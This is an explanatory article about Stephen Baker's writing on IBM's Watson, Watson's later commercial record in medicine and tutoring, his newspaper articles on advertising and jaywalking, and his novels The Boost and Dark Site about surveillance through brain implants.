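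IBM and the show's producers argued for months over the buzzer, and the producers eventually made IBM build a mechanical finger. When Watson had enough confidence in an answer, it could still press in as little as 10 milliseconds after a light signalled that the buzzers were live. In one round it buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues. The best human players anticipate the light, but if they press too early they are locked out for about a quarter of a second. Discover's *What Is Champion?* quotes Jennings, who wrote afterwards that the computer "couldn't be beaten on speed".

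Baker defended the result, telling Roell that reading the clue was one of Watson's great disadvantages and that in 2006 nobody would have thought a computer had any advantages. The comparison with 2006 fairly reflects what IBM achieved, but it does not answer the complaint. When all three players know the answer, the fastest one gets the money, so the final scores exaggerate how much better Watson was at answering questions.

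### What Baker concluded about machines and people

Baker told Cook that Watson's command of English was impressive but "incremental, not a breakthrough". Ferrucci and colleagues also called their progress incremental, though the gains accumulated. The earlier system, Piquant, had been right on only 47 percent of the clues in the top 5 percent by confidence. By 2010 Watson could attempt 70 percent of clues and get about 85 percent of those right. Baker considered the team's pragmatism new, because they combined dozens of rival methods and trusted whichever ones worked.

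Ferrucci's team did not base any of Watson's design on the brain, because it had a deadline and expected that decoding human thought would take decades. Baker saw parallels with human thinking, such as Watson's constant uncertainty, but he attributed them to people and machines facing similar problems.

Baker wrote in the newspaper article *'Watson' has serious limitations* (2011) that the computer "knows nothing". It could produce *Othello* because the title often occurred with "tragedy", "captain" and "Moor", not because it understood those words. It failed on a clue that asked which direction to look for wainscoting, since knowing the answer, "down", comes from having a body and standing in rooms. In a column by Six Pixels (2011), Baker said he had tried not to write that Watson thinks, knows or remembers, but in the last chapter he called the answer panel "a window into Watson's thinking".

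Baker expected general knowledge to lose value as machines supplied more of it. People would have to use what they knew to produce original ideas, and those who could not were likely to be displaced. But he also told Roell that ideas come from knowledge already in the head, and come less easily to someone who must look up 20 things first. These views are consistent only if people earn less from supplying general knowledge but still benefit from having it. He wrote that people would adjust to displacement, as they had after the tractor and the cotton gin, but in that article he did not discuss how long this might take or what would happen to them in the meantime.

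Most reviewers liked the book. Kirkus Reviews' *Final Jeopardy* called it an "excellent case study" and compared it to *The Soul of a New Machine*, Tracy Kidder's 1981 account of a computer company's engineers, which Baker had named as an inspiration. Publishers Weekly's *Final Jeopardy* (2011), whose reviewer had not seen the last chapter, found it "both charming and terrifying" and imagined whole occupations vanishing overnight. The Star Tribune's *Business Bookshelf* (2011) carried a Bloomberg News review that judged that few people had written better about Watson, although Bloomberg News's parent company had declined to keep Baker on in 2009.

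### Watson at work

Baker thought Watson's first job would probably be on technical help desks. He also described IBM's plans for medicine, where doctors might ask Watson for diagnoses or use it to check for dangerous drug combinations. According to the abstract of *Final Jeopardy*, a talk he gave at Microsoft, such machines would be "crashing into the workplace" within a year or two.

IBM found customers for Watson quickly, but the results were disappointing. The health insurer WellPoint signed up to use Watson in September 2011 to help doctors choose treatments, according to Discover. Gorski (2017), in *IBM's Watson versus cancer*, discussed an investigation by the medical news site STAT, which found that Watson had fallen far short of IBM's promise to transform cancer treatment. Toppo (2024) reported in *A Cautionary AI tale* that IBM also spent more than $100 million on an automated tutor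 and had essentially given up by 2017. Pupils gave it shorter and shorter answers, and some typed that they didn't know. Kristen DiCerbo, who worked on a related project at the publisher Pearson, found that Watson could not handle unexpected questions from students.

Baker identified this weakness in 2011, when he said Watson could not carry on a conversation, but he did not apply it to IBM's business plans. His guess about help desks has proved the most accurate, though it took much longer than a year or two. By 2024 IBM was selling Watson's successor, watsonx, to businesses for uses such as customer care.

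Baker was right about Watson's limits but wrong about how long other machines would share them. He told Cook it would be "a long while" before AI could handle the nuance of human communication, and told Roell that people would lead in conversation and original ideas for many decades. Their lead in conversation shrank much sooner. In September 2022 DiCerbo, by then at the online education non-profit Khan Academy, tried an early version of ChatGPT and found that it could use hints she had planted in a story to guess the ending. Toppo also reported her account of a student who asked ChatGPT about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*. ChatGPT replied with a question about whether she had hopes and dreams just out of reach, which led to a whole conversation. ChatGPT runs on a neural network, and Baker, following Ferrucci, had listed neural networks among the technologies that were clever in one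 area and clueless elsewhere.

Tutoring offers a small test of Baker's view on displacement. He had expected people to keep the work that machines did badly. According to Toppo, Varsity Tutors, which worked with 500 school districts, used AI in 2024 to help create lesson plans but left the tutoring to people. An executive there doubted that students would come to love a program as they loved their tutors. Baker thought original ideas would protect people's work, while the executive credited students' attachment to their tutors. This example covers only one trade in one year, so it is weak evidence about employment as a whole.

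## What has Baker written since Final Jeopardy, and what does it say about AI?

Since *Final Jeopardy*, Baker has published newspaper articles, two co-written books and three novels. In 2011 he asked which jobs machines like Watson would take. By 2014 he was more concerned that governments and companies would use computers to manage people. Two of the novels, *The Boost* (2014) and *Dark Site* (2025), explore this concern in a future where people have computers in their brains.

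### Newspaper articles and blogging

During the week of the *Jeopardy!* broadcasts, Baker suggested how the show could make the game harder for computers. Chess has the same pieces and rules as when Deep Blue won, he wrote in *‘I’ll take human ingenuity for $2,000’* (Los Angeles Times, 2011), but people write the *Jeopardy!* clues and can change them. The writers could ask for fewer facts, such as the conquest of 1066, and rely more on judgement, innuendo and human experience. This might have worked against Watson, but probably not against the chatbots of a decade later.

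Two years later, Baker wrote about advertising in "Can Social Media Sell Soap?", which The New York Times published on 6 January 2013. He cited IBM data on Black Friday. According to a summary by Marketing Dive, only 0.68 percent of online purchases that day came directly from Facebook. But a figure like this counts only shoppers who click through from Facebook to the shop. Someone who sees a friend praise a coat on Monday and searches for it on Friday counts as a customer from the search engine. Baker reported that many advertisers saw value in friends' recommendations like this, but were still working out what to measure.

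He compared social media with the early web. While sceptics were dismissing the web, Overture Services was developing advertisements tied to people's searches, which became a huge business. He concluded that people misjudge new technologies because they measure them with old yardsticks, a remark that ClickZ's *Social Media Can Sell Soap to Audiences Who Really Love Soap* singled out for praise. Smith (2013), in *Measuring Social Currency*, took Baker's answer to his own question to be "maybe not", but the comparison with Overture suggests he was more hopeful. It is only one example, though, and plenty of new advertising media have failed. Baker's more useful point, which Smith quoted, was that it is hard to know what to count in "a server farm packed with social data". *The Numerati* had said much more about the amount of data than about this difficulty.

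In July 2014 Baker used Watson to defend jaywalking in *If IBM’s Watson had legs, it would jaywalk* (Baker, 2014). He explained that traditional computer programs follow rules of the form "if X happens, do Y", which are good for putting names in alphabetical order but bad at exceptions. A person who hears that a name is spelled Ximenez accepts it, while a spell-checker keeps changing the X to a J. Watson weighs evidence and calculates odds, and so does a jaywalker, who estimates the speed of a truck, the width of the street and the chance that the driver will accelerate. Baker therefore thought people should be free to cross an empty street against a red light.

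He conceded that some pedestrians are drugged, distracted or bad at judging traffic. New York, where jaywalking was common, had 168 pedestrian deaths in 2013, or about 20 per million residents. Los Angeles, where the police handed out $250 tickets, had 72, or about 19 per million. New Yorkers walk much more, and the totals include people who were crossing legally, so the similar rates don't show that the tickets were useless or that jaywalking is safe.

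The article's wider argument was about freedom. Baker expected governments, employers and insurers to acquire tools to "monitor and optimize our behavior" at the dinner table, at work and in cars. He thought driverless cars would be much safer, because human drivers drink, text and fall asleep, but that passengers would feel "a bit shackled" as the car kept to the speed limit and the most efficient route. Jaywalking would offer a small escape from this control. In 2008 he had told INFORMS that personal data would save people from being treated as herd animals. Now he compared pedestrians under strict traffic rules to herd animals, and he expected the data to bring more control.

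Before *Final Jeopardy* came out, Robin Carey, the chief executive of Social Media Today, asked Baker to help run a regular poll on one of its sites, SmartData Collective. In *A New Fun Feature for Our Community, from Stephen Baker*, Carey hoped the results would be interesting "if not statistically valid". Baker later had a separate blog for *The Boost*. The website that once housed his *Numerati* blog now carries other people's reviews of his books, so its current contents are not a guide to his opinions.

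### Health care and transport

Baker wrote *Where Does It Hurt?* (2014) with Jonathan Bush, who ran athenahealth, a company that handled billing and electronic records for medical practices. The book reached the New York Times best-seller list in June 2014. It argues that American health care is expensive because regulation protects large hospitals from competition, and that entrepreneurs could offer routine care for much less. Patients would shop for care as they do for other things, which requires clear prices and easy access to medical data.

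Bush was not a neutral judge of the argument, since his company stood to gain if doctors moved their records onto systems like its own, though the argument could still be right. The book is in Bush's voice, so it is weak evidence of what Baker thought. Wider access to records makes Baker's earlier worry about health insurers more pressing.

*Hop, Skip, Go* (2019), written with John Rossant, is about transport. According to BrightSight Speakers, the bureau that represents Baker, the book argues that vehicles on the ground and in the air will become "networked, optimized, and increasingly autonomous". The bureau calls this the next stage of the internet and expects it to reshape cities and daily schedules, hurt traditional manufacturers and create new giants. Baker visited AI laboratories in Silicon Valley and Pittsburgh for the book, and travelled to Detroit, Los Angeles, Shanghai, Helsinki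 and Dubai.

Rossant had founded NewCities, a non-profit focused on urban life, and CoMotion, which stages conferences on new forms of transport. In April 2018, NewCities listed Baker as a senior fellow in its Mobility and Society Program. The book's promotion presents optimised travel as an attraction, but Baker had described it in the jaywalking article as a loss of freedom as well as a gain in safety.

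### *The Boost*: a computer in every head

*The Boost* is set in 2072, when 99 percent of the world's population has a networked computer implanted in the brain. Chinese researchers invented the device, called the Boost, in 2032, according to Tor Publishing Group's *The Boost*. It is no bigger than a fly's wing, and people receive it when young. It gives them internet access, extra memory, virtual reality and mind-to-mind communication. Every March some 430 million Americans wake up with a free software upgrade, feeling "smarter, snappier", in a line from the novel quoted in *Paul Di Filippo reviews Stephen Baker* (Di Filippo, 2014).

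The hero, Ralf Alvare, works in the US government office that distributes the upgrades. A few days before the next one, he learns that it contains an open "gate" for surveillance. Americans had negotiated strict privacy terms with the Chinese manufacturers, but the gate would put them under the much looser Chinese standard. Ralf tries to close it, but agents of a Washington lobbyist catch him and tear the Boost out of his head. He escapes to El Paso, where his brother Simon lives, and then crosses through a tunnel to Ciudad Juárez in Mexico.

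Di Filippo wrote that Chinese engineers had inserted the gate and that it would allow unknown kinds of hacking. According to Kirkus Reviews (2014), it would let a company called Varagon collect personal data from people's heads for advertising. Both accounts can be true, since one party could build the gate and another could use it. Either way, the American government has little control over the software it distributes, and the lobbyist, a 93-year-old billionaire named John Vallinger, sends a hired killer after Ralf.

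Publishers Weekly complained that Baker's novel *The Boost* (2014) portrays China as unrelentingly evil, as if the United States were not capable of the same ruthlessness. The portrayal may well be crude, but Vallinger, a character who is not Chinese, is ruthless too.

Americans also have a reason to accept the upgrade. According to Kirkus Reviews, it is meant to make American workers as efficient as their Chinese counterparts, so a country that refused it would fall behind. The upgrade is also harder to avoid than the tracking in *The Numerati*, where shoppers could leave their discount cards at home, because almost everyone in the novel has a Boost and the upgrade arrives overnight.

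People without the implant are called "wild". Boosted people regard them as Neanderthals, and Ralf, a software prodigy, is nearly helpless when he becomes wild himself. Ciudad Juárez has the largest wild population in the world. Its wild residents are beyond the reach of the surveillance and the software companies, but drug lords run the city. One of them, Don Paquito, prints the last newspaper, which Kirkus Reviews called the only outlet for uncensored truth.

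Baker knew this border from his year at the El Paso Herald-Post. Another novel, *Donkey Show* (2022), also goes back to that time. According to his Goodreads profile, he got the idea when a photographer returned from a harrowing experience in Ciudad Juárez.

Much of what people lose to the Boost is ordinary physical experience. They swallow tasteless protein pills while the implant supplies a flavour. They find eye contact painful, and may be having virtual sex while seeming to listen to someone. Ralf tells his girlfriend Ellen that managing his memories of her is easier than managing the relationship. In a scene quoted by Dead End Follies (2015), a man tells Ellen he wants her as she is in real life, and she angrily replies that her avatar is the real Ellen.

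Simon, the older brother, still notices the difference. His generation grew up before virtual reality was any good and was disappointed by it. In a passage Di Filippo quoted, he says Ralf's generation "accepted the virtual as real". This loss is more interesting than the protein pills, because people who have only known the Boost have nothing to compare it with. But in the novel, the wild life also has its pleasures. Espinoza, Vallinger's hired killer, is delighted to lose his implant, because his boss can no longer supervise him and he can enjoy real meals of goat.

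Di Filippo read all this as an allegory of the smartphone. He pointed out that the science of putting computers into brains had hardly advanced in 30 years, while phones had already changed how people talk, court and spend their free time. Implants have advanced since. In 2024 Neuralink gave its first patient, a paralysed man, a chip that let him move a cursor by thought. The chip is a medical aid for controlling a computer and does not supply memories or flavours.

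Critics disagreed about how much Baker did with the idea. Kirkus Reviews called the book "a true delight of a techno-thriller", and Di Filippo thought it explored its theme with sophistication. Dead End Follies liked the premise of technology as a "false friend" but thought the book abandoned it and became an airport thriller with too many characters. The reviewer wanted more scenes like Ellen's quarrel over her avatar.

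### *Dark Site*: the first implants

*Dark Site* takes place 29 years earlier, in 2043. China has launched the Boost, and the United States is testing its own implant, called Victory, in Mexico, according to Chanticleer Reviews' *DARK SITE by Stephen Baker*. Fifteen-year-old Alissa Terwilliger is the only student at her Washington high school with a Chinese chip. Her grandfather, Win Cooper, a software magnate and one of the richest people on earth, arranged for her to get it. He claims he wants her to be among the first to "make magic" with it, but she comes to suspect he has made her a "mule" who gathers secrets for him.

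Control is more divided than in *The Boost*. Two governments compete, and wealthy people can buy early access to either side's technology. Alissa's neighbour Nicole also has a Chinese chip, which the American government gave her to spy on how it works. Alissa then uses an app called Shotgun to secretly see and hear everything Nicole does. By 2072 the Chinese manufacturers supply nearly everyone, so the American chip has presumably failed or disappeared.

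A movement called the Renegades opposes the implants. A drone seizes one of them, Javier, a cousin of Alissa's boyfriend Nate, and takes him to a "dark site", a prison owned and run by corporate interests. Nate is taken too, and these prisons hold people indefinitely, according to the publisher's description in Atmosphere Press' *Dark Site, by Stephen Baker*. Refusing the implants is thus an organised political cause in 2043, whereas in *The Boost* the remaining refusers live on the margins.

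The publisher hints that Cooper may be "part of the problem". A Goodreads reviewer of *Dark Site* says Cooper owns quite a few of the prisons, but gets the boyfriend's name wrong. The reviewer found the technology plausible and thought the prisons mattered too little to the plot.

In the jaywalking article, published two months after *The Boost*, Baker predicted that governments, employers and insurers would monitor people closely, a concern that also appears in his novels. The article did not predict brain implants, secret prisons or a Chinese takeover of American minds, and the novels are not evidence that he expects them. The claim that *Dark Site* "previews the wild adventures we face as our minds meld with machines" comes from the publisher's advertising.

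Atmosphere Press published *Dark Site* on 4 November 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT, but Baker began the project earlier. An undated biography on Porchlight Books' *About John Rossant* page lists *Dark Site* as one of his novels and does not mention *Donkey Show*, so it probably dates from before 2022. A separate, undated Goodreads entry presents *Dark Site* as part of a Boost trilogy. Neither proves that an earlier edition went on sale, and FictionDB lists the November 2025 paperback as the first. If the biography is that old, Baker conceived the novel before ChatGPT existed, so its plot cannot be read simply as his response to chatbots or to the debate about regulating them.
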